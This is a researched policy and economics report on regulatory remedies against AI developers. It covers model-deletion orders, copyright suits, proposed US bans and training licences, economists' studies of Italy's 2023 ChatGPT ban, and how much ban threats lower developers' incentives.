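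The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) describes this as a shift from punishing the misuse of data to pursuing the products built on it. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* points out that deletion takes away the asset a developer hoped to make money from. Developers therefore have more reason to fear deletion than a modest fine.

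Kakao Pay challenged its own penalty and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court found customers had agreed to identity checks and billing but not to the scoring. The case has since widened to a police investigation, and Edaily reported criticism that companies can't predict the consequences when several agencies punish the same conduct under different laws. There appears to be no public confirmation that Alipay destroyed the model. Alipay's daily supply of new data from Kakao Pay had already ended eight months before the order.

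An earlier Korean case did involve a chatbot. In 2021 the PIPC fined the startup Scatter Lab for using people's private messages to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. Luda had also drawn complaints about hateful replies, and Scatter Lab had already withdrawn it and promised to discard the model. The company brought Luda back with a different model in October 2022, 21 months after withdrawing it. That is a long delay for a startup, but the complaints about Luda's replies would probably have forced a rebuild anyway.

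The American FTC has required deletion more often:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was already bankrupt.
- In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete face recognition models trained on its users' photos. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use them.
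- In 2022 the company behind WeightWatchers had to delete algorithms developed with data from children who used its diet app.
- In 2023 the doorbell-camera maker Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully viewed. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its face recognition models and stop using the technology for security in its shops for five years.

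Most of these orders came from settlements, so courts rarely had to decide whether the FTC could force a company to delete its models. Paravision had moved to other data before its order, and Cambridge Analytica had no ongoing development to stop. The FTC is less inclined to seek such remedies under the Trump administration.

Deleting a frontier model would harm many more people, because every business that had built a product on the model would lose access to it. The unlawful data might also be a tiny share of the training data. A regulator that must keep its penalties proportionate would probably try filters, fines or partial retraining first. Supporters of deletion can answer that a fine lets the company keep what it gained by breaking the law, and that developers will be more careful about data if they risk losing the model.

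After deleting a model, a frontier developer would still have its engineers, code and lawful data, and often another model in training. Only a broadly worded order would cover that other model. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the harvested data. Similar wording might cover a new model trained partly on the deleted model's replies.

### Why copyright suits have left models standing

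Authors, publishers and artists have asked courts for similar remedies. In the United States, a court can forbid further copyright infringement and order infringing copies destroyed. In December 2023 the *New York Times* asked for every OpenAI and Microsoft language model that incorporated its articles to be destroyed. No American court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a general-purpose model over copyright.

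The main American defence is *fair use*, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent, especially when the copy is used to make something new that doesn't replace the original.

| Case | Outcome in 2025 | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | February: copying legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use | Ross had already closed in 2021 |
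| Concord v. Anthropic (US) | March: judge refused to bar training on song lyrics while the case continued | Training could continue, and Anthropic kept filters against reproducing lyrics |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | June: fair use, on the evidence these authors had presented | Meta kept them |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | September: $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic kept them but agreed to destroy pirated books |
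| Universal v. Udio (US) | October: payment and a licence | Udio restricted downloads and planned a licensed service |
| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | November: the image model was not an infringing copy | Stability AI kept them |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | November: lyrics memorised in a model were unlawful copies | OpenAI had to stop using nine songs' lyrics, subject to appeal |
| Warner v. Suno (US) | November: settlement and a licence | Suno agreed to retire its models once licensed ones were ready |

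The Anthropic book case shows why both sides may prefer money. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. The settlement covered about 480,000 books. Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, but it agreed to pay about $3,000 per book. The authors avoided an appeal in which they could have lost everything, and Anthropic kept its models. It had announced $13 billion in new investment three days before the lawyers filed the settlement.

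Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), rightsholders who want an injunction have had to show harm that money could not repair. Every licence that a publisher sells to an AI company makes such harm more difficult to show, because it puts a price on the use. In the lyrics case against Anthropic, the judge found that the music publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

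Developers can also settle complaints about a model's replies without retraining it. Before the ruling on lyrics, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing filters and apply them to new models. A filter costs far less than a new model and addresses the harm songwriters can most easily prove.

Courts in Europe disagree about whether a trained model contains copies that a court could order destroyed. The English judge in the Getty case found that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, because short prompts could reproduce them almost word for word. If higher courts accept the Munich view, rightsholders would have a better argument for orders against models, though OpenAI could still try to comply by training its models further or adding filters.

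Suno's agreement with Warner Music comes closest to what the *New York Times* asked for, because Suno agreed to stop offering its existing music models. But it planned to replace them with more advanced licensed models, so the agreement changed who would be paid for the training data without reducing the company's ambitions.

The Ross case is more encouraging for campaigners such as Remmelt Ellen, who proposed funding artists' lawsuits to slow AI. Ross, a small legal research company, said the cost of the lawsuit had stopped it from raising more money, and it closed four years before the judge ruled on fair use. A frontier developer can bear such costs much more easily. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, but he rejected the idea that rulings against developers would halt the technology. He expected the companies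 to find a way to pay because they had so much to gain.

An author who receives $3,000 for a book cannot make Anthropic remove what its existing models learned from it. For artists who object to training altogether, the settlements amount to a forced sale at a low price. Their objection is fair, but no American court has yet accepted it as a reason to take a frontier model away from its developer.

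### The bill to ban superintelligence

Privacy and copyright orders depend on a company having obtained its data unlawfully, whereas the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make development itself unlawful. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

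Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines an AI system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A new cabinet-level department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

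The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even for internal use. The funding ban would stop investors from backing a banned project however profitable it looked, whereas a service ban only lowers the profits they expect.

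Critics mainly object to how much the bill would ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that one trait the bill lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research and hack into computers, another listed trait, so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing frontier models. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

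Some people who share the sponsors' worries also have reservations. The AI researcher Gary Marcus has long called for a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

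Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. Sanders argues that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their leaders admit they are losing control. The bill also addresses the objection about acting alone, since it would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. The sponsors' answer on scope is weaker. The broad list of traits works if they want a pause that covers today's models, but it is a poor definition of superintelligence.

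Sanders has also tried to limit the computing power available for AI. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Existing data centres could keep running, so companies could still train models on the computers they have.

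### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He still wants the law to slow development at its most dangerous stage.

Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could then block a company from releasing a model or even from training one. This goes further than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a power to block or deter deployment. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

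Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combined powers "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model even without an imminent danger if it judged the model too capable for its safeguards. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Anthropic's experience with the June export order gave it reason to want one.

Any such law has to define which models are too advanced. The government could set a limit on the computing power used for training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears human extinction from AI, suggest such a limit in a plan for an international agreement. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of training while people kept using current, safe AI. An inspector can check how much computing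 power a training run will need before it starts. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. *DeepSeek One Year Later* illustrates this with the Chinese company's claim that it had trained its model for $5.6 million.

Amodei considered a limit on the computing power used for AI research but now prefers limits based on what a model can do, because they reward companies for making models safer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until the developer has at least partly trained it. An agency would have to stop some projects based on a forecast of the model's capabilities, or test models repeatedly during training.

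David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the costs but businesses making small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Congress could exempt models well below the frontier, which would meet much of Sacks's objection but would not reduce the danger from small models.

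In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) had raised a different problem with Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. He objected to giving Anthropic's chief executive so much influence over the rules when the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by giving the decisions to public agencies. But Anthropic would still gain if a slower race preserved its lead.

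VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also voluntarily delayed *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. No service ban is known to have delayed a frontier model's training by that long. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and competitors don't have to join in, which is Amodei's reason for wanting a law.

Congress had passed neither proposal by early December. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more interest in AI legislation when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Casar has suggested a narrower ban on AI that repeatedly builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Either measure would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed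 any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins".

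## Measured effects of the Italian ban on users, firms and investors

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected users, whereas the laws that Sanders and Amodei want would target developers directly. Several groups of economists have measured the ban's effects over the 29 days it lasted. Programmers in Italy probably produced slightly less code, shares in Italian companies likely to use AI underperformed, and financial analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts. None of these studies measured the ban's effect on OpenAI.

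### How to measure the effect of a ban

ChatGPT's effect on its users is usually hard to measure because people who choose to use it may already be more motivated or more skilled than people who don't. The Italian ban avoided this problem because OpenAI cut off the whole country at once, with almost no warning, and for privacy-law reasons unrelated to how Italian programmers or companies were doing. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment* because it divides people into groups much as a researcher would in a trial.

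Most of the studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect of the ban = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (similar countries during the ban − the same countries before)

If output fell by 4% in Italy in April and rose by 2% in France, the estimated effect of the ban would be the difference, a fall of about 6%. Taking the difference removes anything that affected both countries, such as Easter. The estimate is right only if Italy would have followed the same trend as France without the ban. Researchers can check that the trends matched before the ban, but they can't observe what would have happened in Italy that April without it. If something else happened only in Italy that month, the estimate would include its effects too.

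### Programmers' output

Three papers use records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub publicly logs the time of every change to an open project, so researchers can follow thousands of people day by day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) finished *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They compared about 1,800 programmers in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The effect then disappeared. They attribute this pattern to people spending those two days looking for ways around the block.

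The 50% fall amounts to about two dozen missing releases, because only 2.4% of these programmers made a release on an average day and only about 960 of them were in Italy. Broader measures of coding did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 programmers. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian programmers' code during the first four working days of the ban, though the programmers closed fewer "issues" (bug reports or feature requests).

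Output unexpectedly rose among less experienced programmers. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these programmers faulty code whose errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The paper's measure of working hours rose for this group too, so extra work may explain part of the increase.

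*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output was 6.4% lower during the ban than expected from the comparison with France and Portugal, and 8.7% lower in the first week alone. It recovered after ChatGPT returned. Output fell most among the newest quarter of programmers, by 15.2%, and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

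| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | First two working days, then three later ones | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether someone released software that day | Whether someone produced code that day | New projects, code changes and proposed changes per week |
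| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, among people with an organisation | No significant change | Output down 6.4% |
| Less experienced programmers | Fall clearer among older accounts | Output and quality up | Output down 15.2% |

*Beyond Code* also measures learning by counting the programming languages that people used for the first time. Italians took up 8.4% fewer new languages during the ban, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. The fall was 15.2% among programmers with a moderate amount of experience.

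The paper's third result concerns knowledge sharing, which includes reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions. Sharing showed no clear change during the ban, but afterwards it rose to 9.6% above its earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues infer that ChatGPT saved programmers time, which they then spent helping others. This is the least convincing of the three results. If ChatGPT encouraged sharing, sharing should have dropped during the ban. In the week-by-week analysis, only the third of the four weeks after ChatGPT's return had a significant increase.

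### Why the papers disagree

The different lengths of the studies can't fully explain their different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper covers four days and *Beyond Code* covers a month, and beginners might work well without ChatGPT for a few days and then get stuck. But *Beyond Code* finds a larger overall fall in the first week than in the month as a whole, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change during that week.

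The papers also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is about half their sample and includes people with six years on the site. They compare the ban with only four earlier days, so one unusual week in Italy could distort their results. *Beyond Code* has a longer baseline and covers the whole ban, so it is the better guide to the month. A fall of a few per cent is plausible, but the disagreement about beginners is unresolved.

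All three papers probably understate their uncertainty. They calculate margins of error as though each programmer responded independently, but there was only one ban, in one country. Anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would have affected thousands of them together.

The outcomes are also imperfect measures of productivity, because programmers may record the same day's work as one change or as ten. *Beyond Code* covers only public projects, so it leaves out most of the code people write for employers. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began. AI tools now do much more of a programmer's work, so a similar ban would probably cause a larger loss today.

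### Getting around the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the ban. They combined data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than this estimate, on a scale where 100 is the busiest day. Over that week, they averaged about 21 points above the estimate.

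The use of Tor, a free network that hides where its users are, changed less. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise, rose by about 9%. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed.

Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT. Some people who searched for a VPN will have given up, and others didn't search because they already had one. Employees had fewer options, because many companies forbid VPNs on their networks.

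Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, examined internet-censorship data from the same weeks and found a fall in one kind of irregular web request. These data probably don't show how many people evaded the ban, because OpenAI, not Italian networks, blocked access.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of VPNs by looking at the first week separately, assuming few people would have set one up by then. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that more people had. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT, *Beyond Code* underestimates how much output they would have lost without it. The 6.4% figure is still a fair estimate of how this ban affected programmers' output, because a ban's effect depends partly on how many people evade it.

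Some people may have switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but neither had launched in Europe, as Bonabi and colleagues point out in *Beyond Code*. That paper does not consider Microsoft's Bing, however, which the Italian order did not cover.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also stayed available. To test whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. The researchers treat these results as similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is within the margin of error, but switching would also make output fall less in the supported languages, so some switching remains possible.

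### Share prices of Italian companies

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied investors' reactions. They matched 228 companies on the Italian stock market with 228 companies of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They then separated industries whose work ChatGPT could do or assist, mainly information and professional services, from the rest. During the ban, shares in these more exposed Italian companies did 8.7% worse than the comparison predicted. (The first-week fall in programmers' output happens to be the same number.)

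The 8.7% estimate is the sum of two gaps. Exposed companies in Italy did about 4 percentage points worse than unexposed ones that month, while in the other European countries they did 4.7 points better. The estimate is therefore not the share of their value that the Italian companies lost, and more than half of it comes from a good month for exposed companies abroad. If the ban was the only reason Italian companies missed out on that good month, the whole 8.7% is its effect. The exposed industries include only a few dozen companies, so news about one or two large ones could also have affected the estimate.

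The effect was stronger for smaller and younger companies. Bertomeu and colleagues think ChatGPT had been helping these companies compete with larger rivals, which would also explain why the Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

An 8.7% loss seems far too large for a month without a chatbot, particularly as people widely expected it to return. Exposed companies' shares also did not rebound noticeably in the two months after the chatbot returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged investors' confidence, perhaps because investors feared more regulation. That would support the argument that even a short ban changes what people expect of future bans. But the shares would also have stayed down after the ban ended if something unrelated to it had caused the fall.

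Jeremy Bertomeu told Savat (2023), in *A cautionary tale*, that regulators should base their decisions on cost-benefit analysis and public input, and that the data showed what can go wrong when they don't. The study provides evidence that the ban did harm, but it did not measure what Italians gained in privacy, so it can't settle whether the ban was worthwhile.

### Financial analysts

The evidence about financial analysts, who forecast companies' profits, is stronger. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy, and compared those in Italy with those abroad who followed the same Italian companies. Any news about a company reached both groups, so it could not easily explain a difference between them. During the ban, the chance that a company's Italian analysts issued any forecast in a given month fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the chance for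 its foreign analysts.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the research, adds a check on whether the ban caused the drop in forecasts. It uses software that detects AI-written text to estimate how much analysts relied on AI. Italian analysts' use of AI fell during the ban, and the drop in forecasts was larger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. Forecasts also became less accurate.

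Investors seem to have had less information as a result. The gap between the price buyers offer for a share and the price sellers ask grew for Italian companies. This gap tends to widen when some investors know much less than others. In the 2023 version of the paper, it grew less for companies with more foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT.

### The missing figures for OpenAI

Other researchers have used the ban to study different kinds of users. For example, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) uses it to examine how many reviews people write. All these studies examine people and companies that used chatbots or might have used them, and none reports how many subscribers OpenAI lost, how many came back, or whether OpenAI changed its spending or research plans. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2023, so there was no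 share price from which to measure investors' reactions to the ban.

The results for users have some bearing on OpenAI's revenue. If programmers and analysts worked less well without ChatGPT, most of them had reason to return once they could. Their losses also put pressure on the government to get the service restored. Bertomeu and colleagues quote Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, who called ChatGPT a work tool for many young people and companies and hoped they could use it again as soon as possible. But if the ban made business customers wary of ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose sales long after the ban ended. Data on Italian subscriptions after April 2023 could show which effect was larger.

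Even with access to OpenAI's accounts, economists could not easily use the same method to measure the ban's effect on its research. OpenAI trains its models for the whole world, so it has no separate research for countries without a ban that could serve as a comparison. Rival developers would also be a poor comparison because they might have gained the customers OpenAI lost.

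## Whether bans lower the incentive to build frontier models

Without figures from OpenAI, the Italian ban cannot show whether bans change developers' plans. Simple arithmetic can show how large a ban would have to be to change them, and companies' revenue, fundraising and release dates since 2023 roughly indicate how close real bans have come to that size.

### What the threat of a ban costs

Suppose a company earns a profit of P every year. Investors prefer money now to money later, so they discount future profit at a yearly rate r, and a company whose profit continues forever is worth P/r. Now suppose a share of the profit, s, comes from places that may ban the service. Each year there is a chance, h, that the company loses that share for good. The company's value is then

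value = (1 − s)P/r + sP/(r + h)

The first term is the safe profit. The second is the profit at risk, which investors discount both for the wait and for the chance that it will stop. The threat lowers the company's value by the fraction s × h/(r + h).

The numbers in this example are invented. Profit is $10 billion a year, the discount rate is 15%, and the yearly chance of losing the exposed markets is 20%, which is high for a permanent ban.

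| Situation | Company's value | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of a ban | $66.7 billion | None |
| 2% of profit at risk | $65.9 billion | 1.1% |
| 25% of profit at risk | $57.1 billion | 14.3% |
| 2% of profit at risk, and the discount rate rises to 16% | $61.8 billion | 7.3% |

A ban in a country that supplies 2% of a company's profit can lower the company's value by at most 2%, even if the ban starts tomorrow. The same threat lowers a fast-growing company's value by more, because more of its profit lies in the future. If profit grew by 10% a year, a threat to a quarter of it would cut the company's value by 20% instead of 14.3%.

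By this formula, a dozen countries with 2% of the profit each would do almost as much damage acting separately as one bloc with 25%. Coordination still matters because it changes the formula's inputs. Regulators are more likely to act when others have acted, which raises h, and countries that would not have considered a ban alone may join one, which raises s.

A company may still have good reason to build its next model even if the threat of a ban lowers the company's value. Suppose the model would cost $20 billion and add $60 billion to that value. If the threat reduces the gain by 14.3%, about $51 billion is left, and the company goes ahead. It would cancel the model only if it expected a gain of less than about $23 billion without the threat. It might also train a somewhat smaller model or start later, so a ban could slow development a little without stopping any project. The size of the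 slowdown would depend on how profitable the company expected the model to be.

### Why a conditional ban costs less

In the formula, the company loses the market permanently. Under a conditional ban, it can comply or leave, so the ban costs it at most the cheaper of those two options plus the profit it misses while the service is offline.

In the example, a country with 2% of the profit is worth about $1.3 billion to the company. If meeting the regulator's conditions costs $100 million, the company will do it. Being offline for 29 days, as ChatGPT was in Italy, would cost another $16 million. If the conditions cost $5 billion, the company will leave instead, so the most the regulator can make it lose is $1.3 billion.

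A bloc that accounts for 25% of the profit is worth $16.7 billion, so it can demand much more, such as an independent safety test before every large training run. This is the best reason to coordinate. But joint action raises only the maximum cost a developer would accept to stay in the market. If every EU country had copied Italy's demands in 2023, OpenAI would have had far more reason to comply, but complying would have taken little extra work because the same forms and privacy notices would have worked everywhere.

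### The case for large joint bans

Supporters of bans can reasonably say that taking a chatbot offline in one country for a month is a poor test of their idea. No developer would readily give up the combined market of the EU, Britain, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. If they all banned models that developers could not show were under control, adding an age check would not be enough to satisfy them.

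Such a threat could also raise the return that investors demand from AI companies. In the example, raising this return (the discount rate) by one percentage point lowers the company's value by about 6%, as much as putting 11% of its profit at risk. Investors with shares in many companies can largely ignore a danger to one of them, because the others may gain from it. They have more reason to worry about a joint ban, which would hurt all the AI companies they own at once.

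Frontier developers need a lot of outside money, and they commit to spending it years ahead. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September (Sacra, *Anthropic*), which is about a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. A company with such large fixed bills would have to borrow, sell shares or cut back if it lost a major market.

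Delay also makes profit less valuable. At a 15% discount rate, profit that arrives a year late is worth about 13% less. The loss may be greater for an AI model, because competitors can make it obsolete within months.

Finally, a ban can influence voters and legislators who have no money in AI. When they see that a government considered a chatbot dangerous enough to switch off, stricter laws may become easier to pass. Nobody has measured this effect, but it could be larger than the effect of lost revenue. A ban could also make stricter laws harder to pass if voters resent losing a tool they use every day.

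### How much revenue a ban could reach

About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that third were at risk, and profit were split between the United States and other countries in the same proportion as revenue, the company's value would fall by about 19% at the invented rates. But this estimate assumes that every foreign country might impose a ban, including those that want more American AI.

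A ban on the chatbot alone would affect much less revenue. Sacra estimates that subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 79% came from customers who pay by use, such as software companies that build Claude into their own products. If the split is the same abroad, a ban on Claude subscriptions in every country except the United States would remove about 7% of the company's revenue. OpenAI would probably lose a larger share, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and the company relies more on consumers.

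An order that also covered business customers would cost Anthropic far more. Amazon, Google and other distributors brought in about 47% of its sales in 2025, so a regulator would have to make sure they stopped selling the model too, though it could find them easily. The European Commission's power under the AI Act to have a model withdrawn would cover these sales.

The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, a very large market, and this has not kept them from building frontier models. But a ban that cut off revenue they already use to pay their bills would be harder to absorb than going without revenue they never had.

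Losing customers also frees up computers. Developers use the same kinds of chips to answer customers and to train models, and in 2026 they could not get enough of them. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. If a ban had cut off some customers that quarter, the company could have rented less or used the chips for research. The freed chips would not make up for a permanent loss of revenue, but a short ban during a chip shortage might not delay training at all.

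### What investors have done so far

The best evidence that European rules can deter investors comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. The number of weekly investment deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect on products. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half.

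These large effects support the claim that legal risk makes investors hold back, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow frontier AI. The venture study measured a gap between two regions, and part of that gap may be money that moved from European startups to American ones. The study also covered small, early-stage companies. Frontier developers raise most of their money in the United States, from investors who can expect them to earn most of their revenue there.

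Investors in Anthropic had a more direct warning in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the order and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Sacra reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in a funding round that February and at $965 billion in May. Anthropic raised another $65 billion after the order.

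A ban that applied to private businesses would do more harm than a ban on federal use, because the federal government was only one customer. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter after the June export order, which applied to private businesses, though this was much slower than the 144% growth of the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts were one reason for the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they had reduced revenue by about $600 million.

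Anthropic's filing to go public contains the most detailed public account of what an AI company fears from the law. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warns that:

- export restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models, as Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarises
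- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI
- courts have not settled when an AI agent's actions legally bind the business that uses it, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*

So the company, or at least its legal team, takes legal risk seriously. American companies list every serious danger they can think of in these filings, partly because shareholders may sue if they leave one out. A warning in the filing therefore does not prove that the company has changed its plans, or that investors will pay less for the shares. The share price might have given some evidence of what investors will pay, but the amended filing of 2 November still left it blank.

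The chance of a repeat, h in the formula, is also hard to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that David Linthicum, the cloud analyst who predicted a chilling effect from the June order, expected the government to issue a similar order six weeks later. No second order appears to have followed.

Spending on AI has grown rapidly despite the bans. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together made roughly $150 billion of capital investments in 2023 and roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Spending might have risen even faster without the bans, but a large effect is unlikely given that this was one of the fastest investment booms on record.

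### Later launches in Europe

Companies have reacted to European law more visibly by delaying launches there. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and UK in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. Anthropic opened Claude's website to the public in the US and UK in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about eighteen months after its US launch.

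Development continued while Europeans waited for these products. Anthropic trained and released a new generation of models, Claude 3, while Claude's website was closed to the EU. A late launch costs a company some revenue, and European customers may settle on a competitor in the meantime. But if legal risk in Europe had seriously weakened the incentive to build models, companies would probably have delayed them everywhere, and there is no sign that they did so in these cases.

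### Who gains when one company is banned

If a ban covers only one company, its competitors get some of the business it loses. If 80% of the lost profit went to other frontier developers, the ban that cut one company's value by 14.3% in the example would make the industry lose only 2.9% of that company's value. The competitors could use the new revenue to build their own models.

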